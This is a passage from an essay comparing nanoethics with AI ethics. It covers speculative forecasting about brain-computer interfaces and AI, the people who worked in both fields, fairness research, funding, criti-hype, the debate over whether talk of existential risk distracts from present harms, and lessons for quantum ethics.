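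Bioethicists have continued the argument. *The value and pitfalls of speculation about science and technology in bioethics* recommends stating one's assumptions and checking them against research in other disciplines. The recommendation follows a debate on "smart drugs" in which ethicists relied on assumptions about how well the drugs work and how many people take them. Johnson and Romanis (2023) warn in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* that judging all bioethics by its practical impact may wrongly restrict speculative work.

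### One word a minute

Some of the forecasts that Nordmann attacked are now old enough to check. He quoted the draft minutes of a 2006 workshop on brain-computer interfaces, devices that turn brain signals into commands. Paralysed patients could spell out words on a screen at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and at 40 in 2006. According to the draft, the devices might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate.

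Forty bits a minute is five letters, or about one word. Conversation runs at roughly 160 words a minute, so the projection required a 160-fold improvement in fourteen years, or a doubling about every 23 months. The trend from 2002 to 2006 was much steeper, doubling every 11 months, and would have reached conversational speed by about 2013. The projected pace is close to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is consistent with Nordmann's suspicion that the workshop had implicitly borrowed the computer industry's curve.

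The forecast failed. The speech implant in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023) reached 62 words a minute, 3.4 times the previous record, which was therefore about 18. Another team's system reached 78 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, but got a quarter of the words wrong, according to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* (2026). Its speed was still the record in *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* (2025), and is just under half the speed of conversation.

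More recent work has improved reliability more than speed. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) followed a man with motor neurone disease who used an implant at home for nearly two years. He averaged 56 words a minute over 183,060 sentences, and more than 99 per cent of words were correct in formal tests. Typing is a closer comparison with the spelling devices of 2006, and Neuroscience News reported in 2026 that an implant user had typed 110 characters a minute, about 22 times the old rate.

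These devices sense signals in the part of the brain that controls movement while a person tries to talk, as NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) explains; they do not read thoughts. Nordmann insisted on this distinction in 2007, arguing that no trend led from controlling a device by concentration to transmitting a thought. The experiment in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025) comes closer to reading thoughts. Three people with impaired speech silently imagined sentences that the researchers had given them, and the decoder got 14 to 33 per cent of the words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary. With 125,000 words, which two of them tried, the error rate was 26 to 54 per cent. Even here, the participants deliberately said the words inwardly, and the system had first been trained on their own brain signals. Still, whether such a device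 might pick up words its user meant to keep private is now a practical question, so nanoethicists' early discussion of mental privacy had some value.

### Assemblers and thinking machines

Nordmann's judgement looks worse on artificial intelligence. In a 2006 essay, Bostrom wrote that assuming AI was impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He concluded that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI made a big assumption, and that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann thought Bostrom was inferring equal probability from uncertainty, and faulted him for asking people to consider the consequences of something "that remains incredible".

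Bostrom had claimed only that two confident assumptions were both unwarranted, not that they were equally probable. He had also offered evidence in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom, 2000), where he used almost the same words to introduce an argument about computing power. He estimated that if speeds kept doubling every two years, the best supercomputer would match even a high figure for the brain's processing power before 2019. He admitted that Moore's Law was only an observed regularity and that the software problem was harder to assess.

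By late 2026, with some thirty years of Bostrom's period left, AI systems were completing software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more and solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Their abilities are uneven, so whether they count as human-level depends on the definition. But human-level AI was no longer an incredible possibility, and it would have been a mistake for a government to rule it out when planning for 2050.

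Bostrom's details were less accurate. He described two ways to produce the software: learning how the brain works and copying its methods, or using nanomachines to take apart a frozen brain and record every connection. Developers instead built the AI systems of 2026 by training large neural networks on large amounts of text and other data. An ethicist who spent 2006 studying the rights of scanned brains would have prepared for a different kind of AI. Some of the consequences Bostrom listed were more useful, including that AI can be copied easily, speeds up research in other fields, and may act as an agent rather than a tool.

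Molecular manufacturing had seemed about as remote, and it still does. No laboratory has built Drexler's assemblers. In 2011, King and colleagues found little relationship between his vision and existing nanotechnology, and Umbrello (2019), in *Explorative Nanophilosophy as Tecnoscienza*, observed that research had moved away from the speculative kind. The forecast Nordmann quoted has not yet failed, because 20 to 50 years from 2007 is 2027 to 2057. But people who prepared for global abundance have so far been unable to use their preparations.

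These outcomes don't refute Nordmann's point about reasoning. An if-and-then is a bad argument even when the "if" comes true, as his example about criminal law shows. Machines do now act on their own over long tasks, but the law need not hold them responsible, since it can hold their makers or users responsible instead. The outcomes give more reason to doubt his confidence that ethicists can recognise an incredible future and avoid wasting effort on it. In 2007 he listed both thinking machines and assemblers as incredible, and he was right only about assemblers. Roache's approach would at least have kept the question of AI open because the stakes were high, but it would have kept the question of assemblers open too. One success picked out in hindsight does not show that speculation is usually worth the time, and the arrival of capable AI does not show that the early ethical discussion of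 it did any good.

### When the vision has funding

Nordmann's exemption would now allow debate about superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than any human. Several leading laboratories openly pursue it, so the vision underwrites funded research. By his rule, ethicists may ask how credible the goal is, what problem it would solve, and how much money, electricity and trust it already requires from people. They would not need to predict when superintelligence will arrive.

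The test depends on money, so it allows debate about a foolish idea with a rich backer but not about a serious danger that nobody is paying to create. It also delays legitimate debate until investment has begun. The exemption may let back in much of what Nordmann wanted to keep out. He himself cited a US government-sponsored report of 2002 that imagined visual communication sometimes replacing speech. Paradromics (2026), a company whose implant is in a clinical study, says it designed its platform to "restore and enhance human capabilities".

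Nordmann could reply that the exemption allows ethicists to criticise such visions, but does not ask them to write rules for the world the visions describe. The two tasks are fairly easy to separate for cells as factories. They are harder to separate for superintelligence, because one obvious reason to reject the laboratories' promise is that the machines might be impossible to control. Assessing that reason requires considering what the machines would do if they existed.

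## How AI ethics formed, compared with nanoethics

AI ethics formed in the 2010s, about a decade after nanoethics, and several people worked in both fields. Their careers are the best evidence that nanoethics influenced AI ethics at all, but most of those careers began in computer ethics, which is older than both fields.

### People who worked in both fields

James Moor asked in a 1979 paper whether there are decisions that computers should never make. Charles Ess, in *In Honor of James Moor*, finds several central elements of today's AI debates in that paper. Moor's 1985 paper "What Is Computer Ethics?" made him one of the founders of computer ethics, according to Daily Nous' *James Moor (1942-2024)* (2024). He argued there that computers let people do things for which nobody has yet made a policy, and that ethicists should help make those policies. He brought a similar attitude to nanotechnology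 when he began writing about it with Weckert.

Two years after the nanoethics chapter, Moor returned to computing with *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (2006), which distinguishes four kinds of machine. An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose use has ethical consequences. An implicit ethical agent, such as an autopilot, has safe behaviour built into it. An explicit ethical agent can represent ethical principles and reason from them, and a full ethical agent would also have the consciousness and free will of an adult human. This scheme draws much more on computing and the philosophy of mind than on Moor's writing about nanobots.

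Patrick Lin's path from nanoethics to AI ethics was more direct, and his group is the clearest example of a nanoethics institution turning into one that studied AI. He was research director of the Nanoethics Group before he moved to California Polytechnic State University in 2007 and formed the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group. The group first focused on nanotechnology, according to Mustang News' *Cal Poly professors lay the groundwork for emerging technology and sciences*, but by 2015 its members were discussing self-driving cars, and Lin was attending a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons. His books include *Robot Ethics* (2012) and *Robot Ethics 2.0* (2017). NSF, which had paid for the nanotechnology centres, later funded his work on the ethics of AI and robots, according to CETEP's *Patrick Lin*.

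Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to bring AI catastrophe into public debate, contributed a chapter to the 2007 nanoethics anthology. The bookseller Fishpond lists its title as "Technology Revolutions and the Problem of Prediction". The chapter shows that he moved in the same circles as the nanoethicists, but he did not get the subject of machine intelligence from them, because he had been writing about it since at least 2000.

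### The roots in fairness research

Much of AI ethics came from people with no connection to nanotechnology. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues proposed a mathematical test for programs that sort people, for example into good and bad credit risks. The program should treat two people similarly if they are similar for the purpose at hand. Deciding who counts as similar is the difficult part, and the researchers drew on political philosophers such as John Rawls for help. Two years later Latanya Sweeney of Harvard showed that online searches for names common among black Americans were more likely to bring up advertisements suggesting an arrest record.

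Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022), in *Economies of Virtue*, describe how the field grew out of such work, civil rights campaigns and a general loss of trust in Silicon Valley. Their account does not mention nanotechnology, but it is short and mostly about industry money, so it could have missed an influence. Still, it gives no reason to think that the founders of fairness research took nanoethics as a model. They had little need of one because they were responding to programs that companies and governments already used.

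AI ethics therefore seems more like a field related to nanoethics than one that developed from it. Several founders of nanoethics came from computer ethics, and some of them later wrote about AI, while fairness research developed separately.

### From a workshop to state laws

AI ethics acquired its institutions quickly. A workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning began meeting in 2014. Two full conferences first met in February 2018: FAT*, which brought social scientists together with computer scientists and became FAccT in 2020, and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. At the first FAT*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented *Gender Shades*, a test of three commercial programs that classified faces by sex. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

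Companies, governments and professional bodies meanwhile published statements of principle. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena identified 84 of them in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019). Companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. Transparency appeared in 73, but no principle appeared in all 84. Phan and colleagues quote the journalist Karen Hao, who complained at the end of 2019 that many guidelines were vague and that few companies could show any change in how they approved products.

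Springer, which publishes *NanoEthics*, also started *AI and Ethics*, whose first volume is dated 2021. By August 2022 the new journal had published Luke Munn's "The Uselessness of AI Ethics", which argued that the field was taking up money and expertise that could do more good elsewhere. *NanoEthics* had likewise published Nordmann's criticism of nanoethics.

Large companies also hired ethicists, which nanotechnology firms had rarely done. Google's arrangements proved fragile. In April 2019, it dissolved an outside ethics council about a week after announcing it. Gebru, who led its ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later.

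By 2026 some duties had become law. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026 that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Outside evaluators have also begun working inside the companies. Anthropic announced in October that six staff members from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to that of its own employees, and OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations in November. Both companies can redact parts of what the evaluators publish. These measures came more from worries about dangerous AI than from research on fairness, so they belong to AI ethics only in the broad sense.

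### Who paid and who could act

Public money created academic nanoethics, and the two main centres closed when the federal grants ended. AI ethics has had more kinds of support. In 2019 NSF and Amazon announced a joint programme of up to $20 million for research on fairness in AI, with each contributing half. Technology companies have also sponsored conferences, doctoral students and joint appointments with universities.

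Phan and colleagues grant that this support has paid for much good independent research. They object that companies gain a reputation for ethics from work that doesn't affect their business, and withdraw their support when the work threatens profits. Their main example, the treatment of Gebru, fits this objection, but the claim that companies support ethics work only while it has little effect is too strong. A year after *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Deborah Raji found that all three companies had reduced their errors on darker-skinned women. However, the researchers had not asked the companies to stop selling the programs, and better accuracy was good for business.

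Phan and colleagues also disclose that their own project began with a grant of 9,000 Australian dollars from a publicly supported academy, and they admit they had noticed that AI ethics was "eminently fundable". Bennett and Sarewitz could have said the same of nanotechnology in 2001.

The difference in products matters more than the difference in money. A nanoethicist who wanted to study molecular manufacturing had no machine to examine, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru could feed photographs into a program and count its mistakes, which the company could then correct. Toxicologists could do something similar with nanoparticles, but few nanoethicists were toxicologists. AI ethicists who worked inside companies were closer to company decisions than outside researchers were, though their employers could dismiss them. An evaluator from METR is not employed by Anthropic but still relies on it for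 access to its models.

When attention moved away from nanotechnology, *NanoEthics* survived by widening its subject. AI ethics, by contrast, has so far attracted more and more scholars. In *The Cost of Staying with the Trouble*, the anthropologist Dawn Nafus (2026), who had led a research group at Intel, counts the contributions to a large conference of science and technology scholars in Seattle. She found that 329 of 1,389, or 24 per cent, were clearly about AI, judging mainly by titles and leaving out doubtful cases. She couldn't recall any other technology becoming so dominant in two decades, and blamed the concentration partly on funders who reserve money for AI.

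Company support has been less steady. Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team while it was rushing AI into its products, although it kept a separate office for responsible AI. After Gebru left Google, she founded a research institute, and the Ford and MacArthur foundations each granted it $1 million in 2021. Because AI ethics has several sources of money, it can survive the loss of one more easily than nanoethics could.

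### A separate ethics for every technology

The old question of whether nanoethics had a subject of its own came back in a wider form. Sætra and Danaher (2022), in *To Each Technology Its Own Ethics*, object to what they call ethical proliferation, the creation of a separate ethics for each new technology. By then there was computer ethics, information ethics, data ethics, robot ethics, machine ethics and AI ethics, among others. Sætra and Danaher accept that all technologies raise ethical questions, but think more general fields of ethics can usually answer them. They give three reasons for thinking the new fields do harm:

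- Nobody can say clearly where one field ends and the next begins.
- Scholars repeat work that others have already done.
- People who know only the narrow field may miss more basic ethical insights.

Their remedy is a hierarchy of fields, meant to direct a question to the level where existing knowledge can help. For example, scholars of data ethics and robot ethics may both ask what a household robot should be allowed to record, and neither gains much by starting without the existing work on privacy.

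This argument is better than the uniqueness argument against nanoethics because it concerns the drawbacks of a separate field, and one can at least look for evidence of duplication. The uniqueness argument requires a field to have issues that no other field shares, a test that medical ethics might fail.

Llorca Albareda and Rueda (2023), in *Divide and Rule?*, replied that Sætra and Danaher chose poor examples. Nearly all concern computing, where neighbouring fields are bound to overlap. Sætra and Danaher left out nanoethics, neuroethics and the ethics of genetic technology, which Llorca Albareda and Rueda consider easier to tell apart. Neuroethics is a fair example, but nanoethics is an odd one, given how loosely people defined nanotechnology.

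Llorca Albareda and Rueda's other replies are stronger. Some of what ethicists need to know comes from the details of a technology and the people who use it, so they can work from these as well as from general principles. Disciplines often share problems and methods, so overlap alone does not show that a field should not exist. They also argue that a field in decline can still be useful to other fields. Nordmann's criticism of speculative nanoethics, for instance, also applies to debates about future genetic technologies.

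The next reply, *To each technology its own ethics?* (Pareto Boada and Torras, 2024), took the other side. It classifies the whole ethics of technology as a "subsidiary" applied ethics and concludes that this status rules out a separate ethics for each technology. That may settle how philosophers should classify their subject, but not whether a university should hire someone who understands both discrimination law and machine learning. Allhoff's pragmatic defence of nanoethics works better for AI, because so many people already live with its products.

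### Criti-hype

AI ethics also drew the complaint about speculation that nanoethics had drawn. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that takes a company's promotional claims at face value and turns them into warnings. For example, a company might say its software can read people's emotions, and a critic might warn that it will manipulate whole populations. Both assume that the software works, and both benefit if the public believes it does.

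*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that cannot do what its sellers claim, describes how this can misdirect a law. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act dealt with mass emotional manipulation. Campaigners then shifted attention to the harm that emotion-reading software does to actual people. Someone can lose a job if an employer trusts a program, even if the program cannot read emotions.

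Vinsel's criticism resembles Nordmann's, but he focuses more on where critics get their picture of a technology than on how they reason about it. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a later essay of his as recommending that scholars who care about harm choose topics where technology is already causing it.

The term is easy to misuse, because a warning is criti-hype only if the promotional claim behind it is false. Umbau's *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype* applied it to an open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The essay dismissed the letter's central claim as nonsense and described ChatGPT as a text generator, not a step towards general intelligence. Given the progress of the next three years, that dismissal looks much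 too confident. The essay's complaint that the press ignored earlier critics such as Gebru is more persuasive, and does not depend on the dismissal. The letter's questions covered propaganda and lost jobs as well as the loss of control over civilisation.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract?

In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* discusses. Leading AI scientists and company heads had just signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The editorial made the same opportunity-cost argument as Nordmann. Critics mostly made this argument in interviews and opinion pieces. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found hardly any scholarly work that systematically developed the case against the existential-risk debate.

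Whether talk of AI's existential risks distracts people from its immediate harms is a factual question, and nanoethicists never tested the equivalent question about nanotechnology. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely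 and how serious each outcome was.

The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people considered more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. One result in the second experiment did suggest distraction, as readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the large number of hypotheses (p = 0.051), and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

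This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or unemployment. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. The experiments can't prove that, because participants rated each risk separately and could worry more about all of them at once, while a foundation with a fixed budget or a legislature with limited time has to choose. They also measured opinions right after a short reading, so they don't capture the effect of months of news coverage, and they didn't measure funding.

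The available evidence on funding gives the distraction claim little support. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute another $1.1 million in August 2023, after the spring's publicity about extinction, and that November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work concentrated on AI's present harms. But nobody knows what they would have given without that publicity. Governments' attention was divided. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs, while most of the risk discussions at Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later were about catastrophe.

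Campaigners may have less reason than they think to fear competition between different worries about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work mainly for advocacy and communications organisations, tested messages about AI and found that concern rose when the messages mentioned jobs, relationships or mental health. Warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public mobilisation. Nafus's count suggests a different problem, the neglect of subjects outside AI. If a quarter of a discipline studies one technology, it may be neglecting water systems or farm machinery, and a survey comparing two kinds of worry about AI would not detect this.

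### Lessons for AI and quantum technology

Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley drew lessons for AI from nanotechnology in a 2023 commentary in *Nature Nanotechnology*, which they summarised in The Conversation. Maynard had helped lead the US government's work on nanotechnology's health and environmental risks. He and Dudley credited nanotechnology's success partly to consulting activists, social scientists and members of the public early. By comparison, they wrote, the White House was consulting the heads of AI companies, and Senate hearings favoured technical experts. They wanted AI developers to bring in people who understand a technology's effects, even if they don't know its technical details.

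The advice is sensible, but the history behind it is uncertain. Stain-resistant trousers and clear sunscreen might have sold well without public consultation, and Mody's survey evidence suggests that the public was never as hostile as the promoters feared. Maynard had also played a large part in the effort he was judging.

The essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* argues that long-term public funding gave nanotechnology researchers time to abandon the original picture of nanobots. Nanobots never arrived, but nanoscale science went into television screens, vaccines and computer chips, whose makers seldom used the word "nano". The essay argues that AI probably could not change its image so easily, because private investors have paid for most of it and companies sell the promised thinking machine itself.

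The most detailed use of the nanotechnology case concerns quantum technology, which includes new kinds of computers, sensors and communication networks. In *From Nano to Quantum*, Shelley-Egan and De Jong (2025) warn that quantum ethicists are repeating nanoethics' search for novel ethical problems. One scholar has called quantum ethics "more complex and delicate" than AI ethics. Shelley-Egan and De Jong expect quantum devices mostly to intensify familiar problems such as insecure data and unequal access, but they also warn against assuming that nothing is ever new.

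Shelley-Egan had worked on DEEPEN, a European project on the ethics of nanotechnology that ran from 2006 to 2009. Its members criticised a "conversational mode" in which everybody could voice a concern without anyone having to make a decision that required a sacrifice. She and De Jong see the same danger in the slogan "quantum for good", which presupposes that the technology should go ahead. They want ethicists to look at who is funding it and whose vision of the future it serves.

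In their view, the debate about quantum technology is closer to nanoethics than to AI ethics. Some of the AI debate is speculative, but much of it concerns products and incidents that people can investigate. Quantum ethicists have few such cases and concentrate on quantum computers, which remain at an early stage. They have given much less attention to quantum sensors, which are closer to practical use. Researchers are already exploring these sensors for medical imaging and finding objects underground.
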